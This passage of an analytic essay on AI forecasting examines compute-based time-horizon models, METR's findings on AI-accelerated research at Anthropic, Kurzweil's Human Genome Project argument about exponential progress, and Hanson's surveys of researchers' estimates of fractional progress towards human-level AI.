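The acceleration since 2024 casts doubt on this argument's first observation. According to Epoch AI's figures, OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025. If the horizon had kept pace, it would have doubled every six months, not every four. The shift to reinforcement learning could explain the difference without refuting the model, but then the growth of total compute is a poor guide to the horizon while the shift lasts.

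### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute among models built with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on two model families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which each include models of several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does.

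One slope fitted all 30 data points fairly well. After allowing for differences between the families and benchmarks, it explained 90.6% of the variation (R² = 0.906). But the horizon rose more slowly among the largest models.

Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, so the ratio of text to parameters fell as the models grew, which may explain part of the flattening. Developers of the models METR tracks probably kept that ratio closer to constant. To correct for this, Whitfill and colleagues replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have achieved the same prediction error, which raised the R² to 0.949. A curve that flattens as compute grows fitted better, with an R² of 0.972, so the correction may not have removed the whole effect.

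The fit covers about four orders of magnitude of compute but only two model families, neither of which includes the reasoning models behind the recent gains. The paper describes the result as consistent with its theory rather than decisive. It also uses γ to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5x a year. This is in line with earlier estimates, but the 95% interval runs from 1.9x to 37x, so the agreement is weak support.

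### The forecast under OpenAI's spending plan

Whitfill and colleagues estimated future compute from OpenAI's own spending projections to 2030, which *The Information* reported in September 2025. They assumed that computing per dollar would keep improving at its past rate. On these figures, OpenAI's compute grows at about the old rate until around 2028 and then more slowly. After 2030, they held growth constant at the 2029–2030 rate.

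If compute growth slows, AI can complete one-month tasks with 50% reliability in 2033 under the model, compared with 2029 under the simple trend. At 80% reliability, the model's date is seven years later than the trend's.

Harder milestones slip further because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown. If the old trend would still have needed s years to reach a milestone when growth slows, the delay is:

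delay = s × (old growth rate / new growth rate − 1)

If growth falls to a third of its old rate, a milestone two years away on the old trend takes six years, a delay of four. One three and a half years away takes ten and a half, a delay of seven. If the horizon doubles every seven months, the year and a half between these milestones corresponds to a sixfold difference in horizon, which is about the usual gap between the horizons at 50% and 80% reliability. These round numbers reproduce the published delays, but they are not the paper's inputs.

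Whitfill and colleagues repeated the forecast with a γ that falls as compute grows, which the flattening in their test suggests may happen. The delay for one-week tasks at 50% reliability rose from two years to seven. If returns do diminish, their main forecast underestimates the delays.

Progress since then suggests earlier dates. If the seven-month doubling trend continued from Mythos, models would complete one-month tasks with a 50% success rate in early 2028, or in late 2028 starting from 8.5 hours, the lower end of METR's interval for that model. If growth fell to a third of its previous rate at the start of 2028, the 8.5-hour starting point would give 2030, three years before the published date. With a four-month doubling time, models would pass this milestone in 2027, before the slowdown began.

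OpenAI's plan is also more than a year old. Epoch AI's figures show no slowdown in OpenAI's spending on compute so far, but the projections did not include one until about 2028. If growth falls to a third of its earlier rate, a revision that postpones the slowdown by one year brings every later milestone forward by two years. Another developer could also reach the milestone first, and Anthropic's spending has been growing faster than OpenAI's.

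### Whether software progress can replace compute

The second equation leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assume that a shortage of compute for experiments limits algorithmic progress, so in their model AI that does research cannot speed up that progress by itself. They acknowledge this and say the forecast holds only until feedback from research done by AI dominates, if it ever does.

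An appendix adds human researchers to the equation, with OpenAI's staff growing 1.6x a year. Halving the growth of compute then slows the growth of the horizon by about 45% instead of 50%. The correction is small because the staff grows slowly, but AI could make the research workforce grow much faster. With the appendix's values, if compute had been growing 3.3x a year, research labour would have to grow about 5.5x a year to cancel out the halving.

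An 11-week METR study of Anthropic in 2026 provides some evidence on whether that is possible. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR found the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Staff using the best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier, but these were informal polls.

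Luisa Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that Anthropic's use of its own AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, though Anthropic redacted most of the reasoning. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano that attributes much of the speed-up to faster growth in spending and other inputs. Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors.

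If METR is right, the horizon can grow faster without faster growth in training compute, which is impossible under the proportional rule when training and experiments keep fixed shares of the total. If AI kept research moving 1.9 times as fast after compute growth fell to a third of its earlier rate, the example's four-year delay would shrink to about one year, and the seven-year delay to two. That forecast depends on whether AI researchers could maintain the pace with few additional chips for their experiments. Anthropic's acceleration does not show that they could, because it happened while the company's compute was growing rapidly.

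### Which horizon counts as human-level

A trend in task length gives a date for human-level AI only if someone chooses a threshold length. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that he did not know whether an 80% horizon of one month would be enough to automate programming or whether the horizon would have to be 100 years. Those lengths are about ten doublings apart. Choosing the longer one makes the forecast date three and a half years later if the horizon doubles every four months, and six years later if it doubles every seven. If a slowdown stretched the doubling time to 21 months, the difference would be 18 years.

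The AI Futures Project doubts that the length of tasks AI can do, its horizon, will keep growing exponentially. An AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite horizon, which doubling at a steady rate never reaches. The group therefore usually assumes that each doubling takes less time than the last, even without help from AI researchers. In Kokotajlo's version of the model, assuming a steady rate instead delayed the predicted arrival of the Automated Coder by five years, to 2034. But the argument shows only that growth in the horizon must speed up eventually, not when.

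Very long horizons may also arrive without human-level AI. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* predicts that by the end of 2026, models will have 50% horizons of years to decades, and 90% horizons of hours or days, on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, but their median date for AGI, if it comes before 2100, was 2050. They defined AGI as AI that outperforms 90% of professionals at nearly all the non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation.

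Models' time horizons are much shorter on companies' real work than on METR's tasks. Naam calculates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while estimates based on METR's scale are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Growing by a factor of 33 takes five doublings, or three years at the slower rate.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that its agents' success rate rose between March and October from 23% to 46% on research tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Fitting a METR-style curve to these figures gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October, a doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, but estimating it requires extending the curve to much shorter tasks.

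The slow growth at 80% may partly reflect a change in the work. According to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI cautioned that staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved. Success also varied widely by type of task, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. When success depends this much on the type of task, the average horizon can grow while some necessary parts of a job remain almost as unreliable as before.

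## The Human Genome Project and the claim that one percent is halfway

Forecasters sometimes state progress as a percentage of the goal instead of in FLOP or hours. Ray Kurzweil has argued for years that a small percentage need not mean a long wait. One of his favourite examples is the Human Genome Project, the international effort to sequence human DNA, which is about 3 billion chemical units (bases) long. The project began in 1990 with a deadline of 2005.

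*The smartest (or the nuttiest) futurist on earth* (O'Keefe, 2007) gives Kurzweil's usual version. Seven years into the project, researchers had sequenced only 1% of the genome, and critics said they could never finish. But 1% doubled every year for seven years is more than 100%, so the project was on schedule. Kurzweil believed that technology in general was then near a similar 1% point.

### Converting a percentage into doublings

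A quantity that has reached a fraction f of its target still has to grow by a factor of 1/f. The number of doublings left is therefore:

n = log₂(1/f)

This is the date formula with time counted in doublings instead of years. At 1% of the target, 6.6 doublings remain, at 10% 3.3 remain, and at 50% one remains. Kurzweil rounded 6.6 up to seven doublings, which would take the project to 128% of its target.

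A linear forecast assumes that researchers add the same number of bases every year. For a project that is seven years old, the table gives one forecast based on the average pace since the start and another based on the pace of the latest year. The second pace is faster because the latest year accounts for half of a total that doubles every year.

| Share done after seven years | Doublings left (years, if the total doubles yearly) | Years left at the latest year's pace | Years left at the average pace |
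|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.6 | 198 | 693 |
| 2% | 5.6 | 98 | 343 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 18 | 63 |
| 50% | 1 | 2 | 7 |

At 1% complete, the waits predicted by linear growth are 30 to 100 times as long as the wait predicted by exponential growth, but at 50% they are only two to seven times as long. The choice between linear and exponential growth therefore matters most early on, when forecasters have the least data to go on. Overstating the completed share by a factor of two roughly halves the linear waits but shortens the exponential one by only a year.

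### Halfway from which starting point

In a later talk, Kurzweil (2007) said that researchers had collected one ten-thousandth of the genome by 1989 and 1% after seven and a half years of the project, half of the 15 years planned. Going from 0.01% to 1% takes 6.6 doublings, exactly as many as going from 1% to 100%, so 1% is also halfway in doublings. More generally, a process that starts at a fraction f₀ and has reached f has completed this share of its doublings:

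log(f / f₀) / log(1 / f₀)

Whether 1% is halfway depends on the starting point. Measured in doublings, 1% is a third of the way to 100% from 0.1%, two-thirds of the way from 0.0001%, and 79% of the way from a single base. In every case 6.6 doublings remain, so a forecaster who knows the present share and the doubling time can ignore the starting point.

Kurzweil's comparison with technology in general doesn't fit this arithmetic. Technology that was at 1% in 2007 and doubled every year would have reached its target around the start of 2014, but he told O'Keefe that computers would surpass human intelligence by 2027. To take until 2027, technology would have had to start at about one millionth of the target and double every year, or start at 1% and double every three years. The 1% was a figure of speech, since nobody had measured it.

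### The record of finished sequence

The project's strictest count covered "finished" sequence, which has no more than one error in 10,000 bases. In late 1996, about six years into the project, Human Genome News' *Ramping Up for Production Sequencing* (1996) reported that close to 1% of the genome had been sequenced. The US National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI) put the share at about 6% in its September 1998 goals. *Assessing the Quality of the DNA Sequence from The Human Genome Project* counted 227 million finished bases in public databases around the end of that year, and NHGRI's *Human Genome Project Announces Successful Completion of Pilot Project* reported 260 million in March 1999.

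The figure for March 2000 comes from a private tally that a graduate student at the University of Washington began in the 1990s. According to Strategic Genomics' *Methods*, he downloaded every finished stretch of human sequence of at least 10,000 bases, which came to 621 million bases. He then compared 1.7 million random pairs of stretches to estimate how much of the genome laboratories had sequenced twice, and subtracted 50 million bases for this overlap. The last figure in the table, from the Department of Energy, is a share of the gene-containing part of the genome.

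| Date | Finished share | Share if it had doubled yearly from 1% in late 1996 |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1996 | 1% | 1% |
| September 1998 | 6% | 3.6% |
| Around January 1999 | 7.6% | 4.4% |
| March 1999 | 8.7% | 5% |
| March 2000 | 19% | 10% |
| June 2000 | 24% | 12% |
| April 2003 | 99% | 86% |

Kurzweil's central claim holds up well. The finished share of the genome went through its last 6.6 doublings in about six and a half years, an average of close to one year per doubling. It doubled about every nine months from late 1996 to September 1998, but every 17 months after June 2000.

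The first half of the story has less support. The figure of one ten-thousandth comes from Kurzweil, who dates it to 1989 in the 2007 talk. *Review of Kurzweil, 'The Singularity is Near'* quotes a passage from the book in which he describes it as a year's work by biochemists who were sceptical of the project in 1990. Growth from that figure to the official 1% in 1996 implies an average doubling time of roughly a year, but two points can't show whether the growth between them was exponential.

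### Kurzweil's different versions

Kurzweil places the 1% somewhat too late. Judging from the 1996 and 1998 counts, the finished share was probably about 2% after seven years of the project and 4% after seven and a half. If it had been only 1% in the spring of 1998, yearly doubling would have finished the sequence in late 2004, a year and a half after the project ended. *Expect exponential progress*, his article in The Christian Science Monitor, dates the 1% more loosely to the mid-1990s and notes that the project finished two years early, which is closer to the record.

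In a talk the year before, Kurzweil (2006) gave a much less accurate version, saying that sceptics were still complaining ten years in, when the project had finished 2%. The project had actually finished 24% by June 2000, and yearly doubling from one ten-thousandth in 1990 would have given 10% by that year. Yearly doubling from 2% in 2000 would have taken until about 2006 to reach 100%, so the project would have missed its deadline.

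Some of the confusion may come from people counting different things. In August 1997 the National Library of Medicine said its GenBank database held nearly 10% of the human genome, when the finished share was probably about 2%. Reaching 100% takes 3.3 doublings from 10% and 5.6 from 2%, a difference of more than two years if the share doubles every year.

The choice of measure mattered again in June 2000, when the project announced a working draft, which had gaps and more errors than a finished sequence. In *Public or private*, Walgate describes a puzzled television reporter at the London news conference. The project had covered 97% of the genome with DNA fragments, sequenced 87% and finished 24%. At one doubling a year, the remaining work would take two weeks, ten weeks or two years, depending on which figure was used. The finished sequence took almost three more years.

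Even the people running the project misjudged that last stage. NHGRI's *International Human Genome Sequencing Consortium Announces "Working Draft" of Human Genome* (2000) predicted that the final sequence would probably come well before the 2003 target. Machines had produced most of the draft, but closing gaps and resolving discrepancies took more human labour, and the project was not finished until April 2003.

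### Why sequencing sped up after 1996

The project had sequenced so little by 1996 mainly because it had planned to do other things first. Human Genome News explained that the project had until then concentrated on genome maps, software and automated methods, to make sequencing cheap enough to do on a large scale. A critic who divided 1% by six years to get an annual rate was including years in which sequencing was not the main work. Kurzweil also left out this preparation when he presented the low figure as the normal beginning of an exponential curve.

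Laboratories then tested large-scale sequencing in pilot projects for three years. At one of them, the Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute, output rose almost tenfold in a year, according to *DOE Joint Genome Institute Exceeds DNA Sequencing Goal* (Human Genome News, 1999). Full-scale work began in March 1999, and the draft grew faster than the finished sequence. The Department of Energy (2000) reported that the project had reached its second billion bases four months after the first.

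Russo's *Stepping Up Mouse Sequencing* reports that Bob Waterston, who ran the sequencing centre at Washington University in St. Louis, gave geneticists two reasons for the acceleration. Sequencing machines were new and better, and the company Celera Genomics had announced in 1998 that it would sequence the genome too. Waterston illustrated the second reason with a large photograph of a scowling Craig Venter, who headed Celera. Russo's *Genome Project Moves Up Deadline for 'Working Draft'* also links this competition to the decision to move the draft's deadline from December 2001 to spring 2000.

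The laboratories could meet the new deadline because funders gave them much more money. In 1995 the Wellcome Trust, a British charity, promised the Sanger Centre $75 million over seven years, about $11 million a year. In March 1999 the Trust made $77 million available for the next 12 months, and NHGRI awarded $81.6 million to three American laboratories.

Kurzweil's own prices show how much this spending mattered. In the 2006 talk he said that the cost of sequencing one base fell from $10 in 1990 to two cents in 2004, a factor of 500, so it halved every 19 months, not every year. If spending on sequencing had stayed constant, the finished share would have doubled about every 19 months, and going from 1% to 100% would have taken ten years instead of six and a half. The rest of the growth required a larger budget or a larger share of the existing one, just as training compute has grown through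 larger budgets as well as cheaper chips.

The completion date was therefore partly a decision. The NHGRI goals of 1998 called finishing by 2003 "highly ambitious, even audacious" when the work was 6% done. They also listed the capacity that laboratories would need, at least 500 million finished bases a year. The laboratories eventually exceeded 1,400 million, according to the Department of Energy. When managers can add machines and staff to meet a deadline, finishing on schedule is weak evidence for a law of exponential progress, because the deadline helped produce the growth.

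### How people misjudge exponential growth

Kurzweil blamed the critics' pessimism on a habit of thinking linearly. Psychologists and economists have found this habit in experiments and call it exponential growth bias. *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021) illustrates it with the legend of the inventor of chess, who asked a ruler for one grain of rice on the first square, two on the second, four on the third, and so on. The 64 squares need about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ grains. After half the squares, the ruler would have given about 4 billion, less than a billionth of the total.

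In the study *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (2020), participants estimated the total number of cases on each of the previous five days, 17 to 21 March. Cases had grown exponentially, but the average estimates lay almost on a straight line. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and underestimated the growth over the whole period by 45.7%. They were recalling numbers that had been in the news all week, so the bias affects estimates of past growth as well as predictions.

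*How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020) reports another experiment, which tested whether people understand what slower growth achieves. Subjects estimated the number of infections under fast growth, the number under slow growth, and the number that slowing the disease would avoid. The number avoided should equal the difference between the other two. Among subjects who estimated avoided infections first, 66% gave a number smaller than the difference between their other two estimates when the question stated growth as a rate, and 76% did so when it used doubling times. Only 14% and 5%, respectively, gave exactly the difference. Most of these subjects therefore underestimated the benefit of slowing the disease by more than their errors about growth could explain.

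Kurzweil leaves out this second result when he uses the bias. People who underestimate the difference between fast and slow growth will also underestimate how much a slowdown delays a forecast date. A share of 1% that doubles every year passes 100% within seven years, but if it doubles every two years, it reaches only 11% in that time.

The experiments also can't show that the genome project's critics were wrong to doubt it. In both studies, growth was exponential and the participants had to estimate its size. The critics first had to judge whether sequencing would speed up at all, which depended on machines that laboratories had not yet bought and budgets that funders had not yet approved. Kurzweil names none of these critics in his talks, so it is hard to check whether they made an arithmetic mistake or expected less money.

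### What the percentage measured

The percentage of the genome sequenced was informative because researchers knew the total in advance. Strategic Genomics' *How much of the human genome has been sequenced* began its tally with an estimated length of 3.0 to 3.2 billion bases. That range spans less than a tenth of a doubling, or about five weeks if the amount sequenced doubles every year.

Human-level AI has no such total. Compute can be counted as precisely as bases, but the medians of Cotra's six anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹ FLOP, a range of 43 doublings. A training run that is 1% of the way to the lowest median is a tiny fraction of a percent of the way to the highest. Ability doesn't even have an agreed unit, because two tasks that AI has learned may differ enormously in how much they contribute to human-level AI, whereas every finished base counted equally towards the genome.

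The genome project also had a repeatable method. Laboratories broke mapped pieces of DNA into fragments, sequenced the fragments, assembled them by their overlaps and then filled the gaps. The NHGRI goals said in 1998 that the technology for finishing was "at hand", although some difficult regions needed more research. AI researchers still disagree about whether larger versions of existing models can reach human level, so they can't assume that the methods that produced the progress so far will also produce the rest.

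The Human Genome Project's goals defined the finished genome as the part that laboratories could copy and sequence with the technology of the time. This excluded long repetitive stretches, including the centres of chromosomes. By Strategic Genomics' count, the project finished 2.86 billion bases, or 92.3% of the 3.1 billion expected in 1995. The shortfall arose partly because the genome was smaller than expected and partly because the project had excluded some regions. If the total had doubled every year, it would have gone from 92.3% to 100% in six weeks. But researchers did not publish a complete human genome until 2022, after they had developed machines that could read much longer pieces of DNA.

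Kurzweil himself distinguished between collecting the sequence, which he described as an exponential process, and understanding it, which he called "another even more daunting process". Researchers can count the bases they have read but have no comparable measure of how much of the genome they understand. Building human-level AI is more like understanding the genome than sequencing it, so any percentage for it depends on someone's judgment or a chosen set of tests.

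## Hanson's question about how far AI has come

Robin Hanson, the economist who had questioned Moravec's examples in 1998, tried to use researchers' own judgment to estimate what percentage of the way to human-level abilities AI had come. He had worked in AI from 1985 to 1993, at Lockheed and then at NASA, and in August 2012 he went back to a conference on reasoning with probabilities. The most impressive system he saw there wrote sentences describing short videos, and human judges rated 27% of the sentences true. In *AI Progress Estimate*, Hanson guessed that his old field had come 5% to 10% of the way in twenty years and that progress had not noticeably sped up.

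On this scale, 0% is where the field stood twenty years earlier and 100% is human-level ability at the field's own tasks. A few equally experienced colleagues roughly agreed with him. Until 2017 he asked other researchers he met at conferences and private events the same question, about 15 in all, and he often also asked whether progress was speeding up.

AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014) lists the answers, and the table below includes most of them. The last column gives the years remaining if a subfield keeps its average pace. A subfield that covered a share f of the distance in the past twenty years needs 20 / f years in total, so 20 / f − 20 remain.

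| Subfield | Who answered, and when | Share covered in twenty years | Change of pace | Years left at a constant pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constraint satisfaction | Boi Faltings, 2013; Henry Kautz, 2016 | Over 100% | – | 0 |
| Natural language processing | Claire Cardie, 2013 | 20% | – | 80 |
| Language | Henry Kautz, 2016 | 10% | Faster | 180 |
| Knowledge representation | Murray Shanahan, 2012 | 10% | None | 180 |
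| Constraint reasoning | Francesca Rossi, 2015 | 10% | Slower | 180 |
| Reasoning with probabilities | Hanson and colleagues, 2012 | 5–10% | None | 180–380 |
| Analogical reasoning | Melanie Mitchell, 2012 | 5% | None | 380 |
| Early human vision | Timothy Meese, 2014 | 5% | Slower | 380 |
| Big data analysis | David Kelley, 2015 | 5% | Faster | 380 |
| Robotics | Jeff Legault, 2016 | 5% | Faster | 380 |
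| Robotic grasping | Aaron Dollar, 2014 | Under 1% | Faster | Over 1,980 |
| Computer-assisted training | Wendy Hall, 2013 | Under 1% | – | Over 1,980 |
| Explanations people can understand | Thore Husfeldt, 2017 | Under 0.5% | – | Over 3,980 |

Hanson suspected that 5% to 10% was typical. He concluded that, at current rates of progress, human-level AI was probably at least a century away, and perhaps many centuries.

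The answers about pace changed while Hanson was collecting them. All three reports of no change date from 2012. The four researchers who saw acceleration answered between 2014 and 2016, and three of them said it began between about 2011 and 2013, around the time of AlexNet's breakthrough in image recognition.

### Decades or centuries from similar questions

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) extrapolated Hanson's answers and compared them with a larger survey. It assumed that each subfield would keep its average pace and that human-level AI would arrive when the median subfield reached human level. The median wait was 372 years from 2020, which gives 2392.

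That number is less precise than it looks. An answer of 5% in 2012 gives exactly that result, since 20 / 0.05 is 400 years, and subtracting the 20 years of progress already made and the eight years from 2012 to 2020 leaves 372. Five people answered 5%. If the typical answer had been 10%, the wait would have been 172 years.

In the larger survey, the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, machine-learning researchers reported how long they had worked in their area and what fraction of the distance to human level it had covered in that time. AI Impacts left out answers of 100% or more and extrapolated from the remaining 107. The median result was 2056, a wait of 36 years from 2020, which is a tenth of the wait from Hanson's survey. The 2016 survey also included a direct question about when human-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of having arrived. The median answer was again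 2056, though other wordings gave less consistent results.

Much of the gap comes from differences in the respondents' experience. Hanson asked only people with at least twenty years in their subfield, and few of the 2016 respondents had worked that long. The last column of this table gives an example of an answer that would produce each wait, not survey data.

| Respondents | Number | Median wait from 2020 | An answer that gives this wait |
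|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 survey, under 10 years in the field | 69 | 24 years | 15% in 5 years |
| 2016 survey, 10 years or more | 38 | 86 years | 10% in 10 years |
| 2016 survey, 20 years or more | 8 | 142 years | 12% in 20 years |
| Hanson's survey | About 15 | 372 years | 5% in 20 years |

In these examples from the 2016 survey, the percentage hardly changes even though the period grows from five years to twenty. AI Impacts suggests that most of the progress may have been recent, in which case newcomers had seen nearly all of it. Two-thirds of the respondents said that progress in their area was accelerating. Newcomers may also have overrated the progress they had seen.

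Researchers may instead say something like 10% whenever they mean "real progress, but a long way to go", however many years they are describing. The extrapolated wait would then mostly reflect how long the respondent had been in the field.

Experience doesn't explain the difference between 142 and 372 years. The answers behind those figures were 12% and 5% in twenty years, and with eight people in one group and about 15 in the other, the difference could easily be chance. The choice of subfields may also matter, since Hanson's list included analogical reasoning and knowledge representation, which nobody in the 2016 survey named.

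In 2016, answers from researchers who described their area as machine learning or deep learning as a whole implied a wait of 32 years, compared with 44 years for those who named something narrower, such as robotics. This is odd because machine learning as a whole should reach human level only once its parts have, so the broad answers should imply the longer wait.

### One answer at a constant and a rising pace

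If a researcher says that a field has covered 10% of the distance to human-level AI in twenty years, its average pace is half a percentage point a year. At that pace, the remaining 90 points would take another 180 years.

Now suppose the pace has been doubling every d years and continues to do so. The distance covered after t years is then proportional to 2^(t/d) − 1. If the field covered a share f in the first twenty years, the wait for the rest is:

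wait = d × log₂(1 + (2^(20/d) − 1) / f) − 20

For f = 10% and d = 10 years, this is 10 × log₂(31) − 20, or about 30 years.

| Share covered in twenty years | Constant pace | Pace doubles every 20 years | Every 10 years | Every 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 380 years | 68 years | 39 years | 21 years |
| 10% | 180 years | 49 years | 30 years | 16 years |
| 20% | 80 years | 32 years | 20 years | 11 years |

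A small acceleration can cut the projected wait from centuries to decades. If the pace doubles every twenty years, a field that covers 10% of the distance in two decades covers 4.1% in the first and 5.9% in the second. Someone looking back from memory could easily call that steady progress, but the wait for the remaining 90% is 49 years, compared with 180 at a constant pace. Hanson's respondents who noticed no acceleration therefore gave the constant-pace calculation much weaker support than they might seem to.

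Neither survey shows which column a forecaster should use. The 2016 survey recorded whether respondents thought progress had been faster in the first or second half of their time in the field, but not how much faster.

### A distance without a unit

The answers about constraints differed widely. Constraint satisfaction means finding values that meet a set of conditions, as in drawing up a timetable. Faltings and Kautz said that programs had matched people at this twenty years earlier. Rossi, an expert in the closely related area of constraint reasoning, said 10%. They may have had different tasks in mind, because the question asked for a percentage without saying what to count.

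Even an agreed measurement leaves room for disagreement. Imagine a speech-recognition program that gets 80% of words wrong, and suppose people get 5% wrong. Twenty years later the program gets 60% wrong. It has removed 20 of the 75 percentage points that separated it from people, or 27% of the distance, and at a constant pace it will need another 55 years. But researchers often think of errors in proportions. The error rate has to fall by a factor of 16 in total and has so far fallen by a factor of 1.33, which is 10% of the distance on a logarithmic scale:

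ln(80 / 60) / ln(80 / 5) = 0.288 / 2.77 = 10%

By that measure the wait is about 173 years. Both percentages describe the same program accurately. The first extrapolation is right if researchers cut the error rate by the same number of percentage points each year, and the second is right if they remove the same proportion of the remaining errors each year.

Whether the pace of progress is constant or rising depends on how distance is measured, so neither is a neutral assumption. Hanson's respondents did not say which measure they were using. The share they reported can be converted into doublings, as Kurzweil did for the genome, only if the quantity being measured doubles.

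Training compute is an input to AI research, and at its pre-2010 doubling time of 21 months it grew nearly 3,000-fold in the twenty years Hanson asked about. If it kept growing at that rate for another 372 years, it would increase by a factor of about 10⁶⁴. Starting from GPT-3, training runs would end up more than 40 orders of magnitude above Cotra's estimate of the computation done by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history. Human-level AI seems very unlikely to need that much. If compute stopped growing long before then, there would be little reason to expect the old pace of AI progress to continue.

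Hanson expected hardware progress to slow. According to Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), he argued in *The Age of Em*, his book about a future economy run by emulated human brains, that algorithms had improved about as fast as hardware costs had fallen, probably because better hardware made better algorithms possible. Bayesian Investor gave this explanation less than a 50% chance of being right, since a third factor might have driven both trends.

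But if he was right, his extrapolation should have allowed for faster growth in compute as well as slower. Since 2010, training compute has doubled about 3.5 times as fast as before. If progress depended only on the number of doublings, the remaining 90% in the example would take 51 years instead of 180.

### Why Hanson trusted veterans

Hanson defended his choice of respondents in a 2019 interview, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that people who have worked on AI for decades know how wide a range of problems a general system would have to handle. A newcomer might take AlphaGo's success at the board game Go as a sign that human-level AI was close, whereas a veteran could list the simplifications that made Go easier than most tasks. Researchers in the 1960s had made a similar mistake about chess.

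Hanson also drew on a psychological theory about how people think at different levels of abstraction. Researchers asked about AI in general tend to rely on a simple theory and give dates 40 or 50 years away, but they remember the obstacles when asked about a problem they have worked on for twenty years. He compared this to feeling sure of having a happy marriage someday but unsure whether things will work out with a particular partner next week.

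His evidence against the direct question was that researchers' answers changed with its wording. They gave much later dates for most people losing their jobs than for computers being able to do nearly everything. Later results strengthen this point. In *FAQ*, Katja Grace (2025) counts four rounds of the survey that began in 2016. In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116, although an occupation consists of tasks.

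This is a good reason to distrust direct forecasts, but it does not make the percentages reliable. They may depend just as much on the period a question covers, as the 2016 answers suggest.

*Shrinking AGI timelines*, by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, points out that researchers with expertise in one kind of algorithm are not necessarily good at judging trends across a whole field. The same applies to veterans. Hanson partly avoided this problem by asking people only about their own subfield and doing the extrapolation himself. But this also meant that nobody he asked had to consider whether a method from elsewhere might replace theirs.

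The sample drew more criticism. In a 2016 review for Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser described the respondents as "people Robin Hanson happened to ask about AI progress". He gave more credit to a survey of the 100 most cited living AI scientists, whose median date for a 50% chance of human-level AI was 2050. In a review of *The Age of Em*, Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had passed over surveys with validated methods in favour of informal ones that suited his views. Bayesian Investor replied that forecasting research supports combining approaches, so readers should be glad to have both.

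### Fields as researchers once defined them

Hanson asked about each field as people had understood it twenty years earlier. Otherwise, he argued, researchers could look back and define the field by whatever had gone well. The 2016 survey had no such safeguard, and some respondents gave their area as "deep learning", a name that became common only after the approach had started to succeed.

Bayesian Investor answered that some changes in a field are fads but others reflect what researchers have learned. AI was so immature in the 1990s that many of its subfields were probably dead ends. The post distinguished two kinds of subfield, both of which appear on Hanson's list. Some are sets of tasks that a general AI must handle, such as vision or language. For these, the median subfield is a reasonable guide to progress, though the slowest ones may matter more. Others are guesses about the best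 route to intelligence, and a few good guesses can make the rest obsolete. The post's example was genetic algorithms, which imitate natural selection and were losing out to neural networks.

### The subfields in 2026

Language provides the clearest test. At a constant pace, Cardie's 2013 estimate of 20% would have grown to 33% by 2026, and Kautz's 2016 estimate of 10% to 15%. Even if Cardie's pace had risen in step with training compute, the estimate would have reached only about two-thirds. In Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says that translation now "seems like a solved problem", although the amount of work for translators has not dropped.

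In 2014 Peter Norvig of Google told Hanson that speech recognition and translation had become usable over the previous twenty years, but that deeper question answering still had far to go. SimpleBench tests part of that ability with common-sense questions, such as how many ice cubes are left in a frying pan after three minutes. Kirgis (2026), in *AI is Getting Wiser and Less Dumb*, reports that advanced high-school students score about 75% and that models like o1 scored about half that. By March 2026 some models had roughly reached the human level. Some of the methods behind such gains, like longer reasoning and voting among several attempts, make each answer considerably more expensive.

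Mitchell's 5% for analogical reasoning would have grown to only 8.5% by 2026. She had helped develop Copycat, a program for puzzles such as "if abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to?" By about 2023, general-purpose language models could solve most simple puzzles like these. That is far more progress than her estimate would suggest, but it is limited evidence about analogy in general, because the puzzles are short and the models could learn from many examples online.

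In the 2019 interview, Hanson qualified his method by saying that past experience is a guide only while the problems, tools and incentives stay similar. They changed in language research because large models trained on text displaced many of the specialised methods his respondents had spent their careers on. Bayesian Investor's warning about obsolete subfields proved correct in that field.

When GPT-3 was in the news, Hanson's own median date for human-level AI had moved to about 2150, more than two centuries before the 2392 implied by his survey. He gave the new date in *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, where he was "pretty sure" that human-level AI would not come within thirty years. He also wrote that "we are quite bad at judging distances in this terrain", which is as much a problem for the percentages his veterans gave as for the optimists he was criticising.

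He suggested instead watching how much the world economy pays for AI compared with human workers, a share he said was very low and rising very slowly. The share is still low, since Anthropic's annualized revenue in early 2026 was less than 0.03% of world output, but that revenue was growing very fast.

The physical subfields have not had such a clear test. Robotic grasping, for which Dollar's answer was under 1%, may still be very far from human level.

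## Scores that rate AI as a percentage of general intelligence

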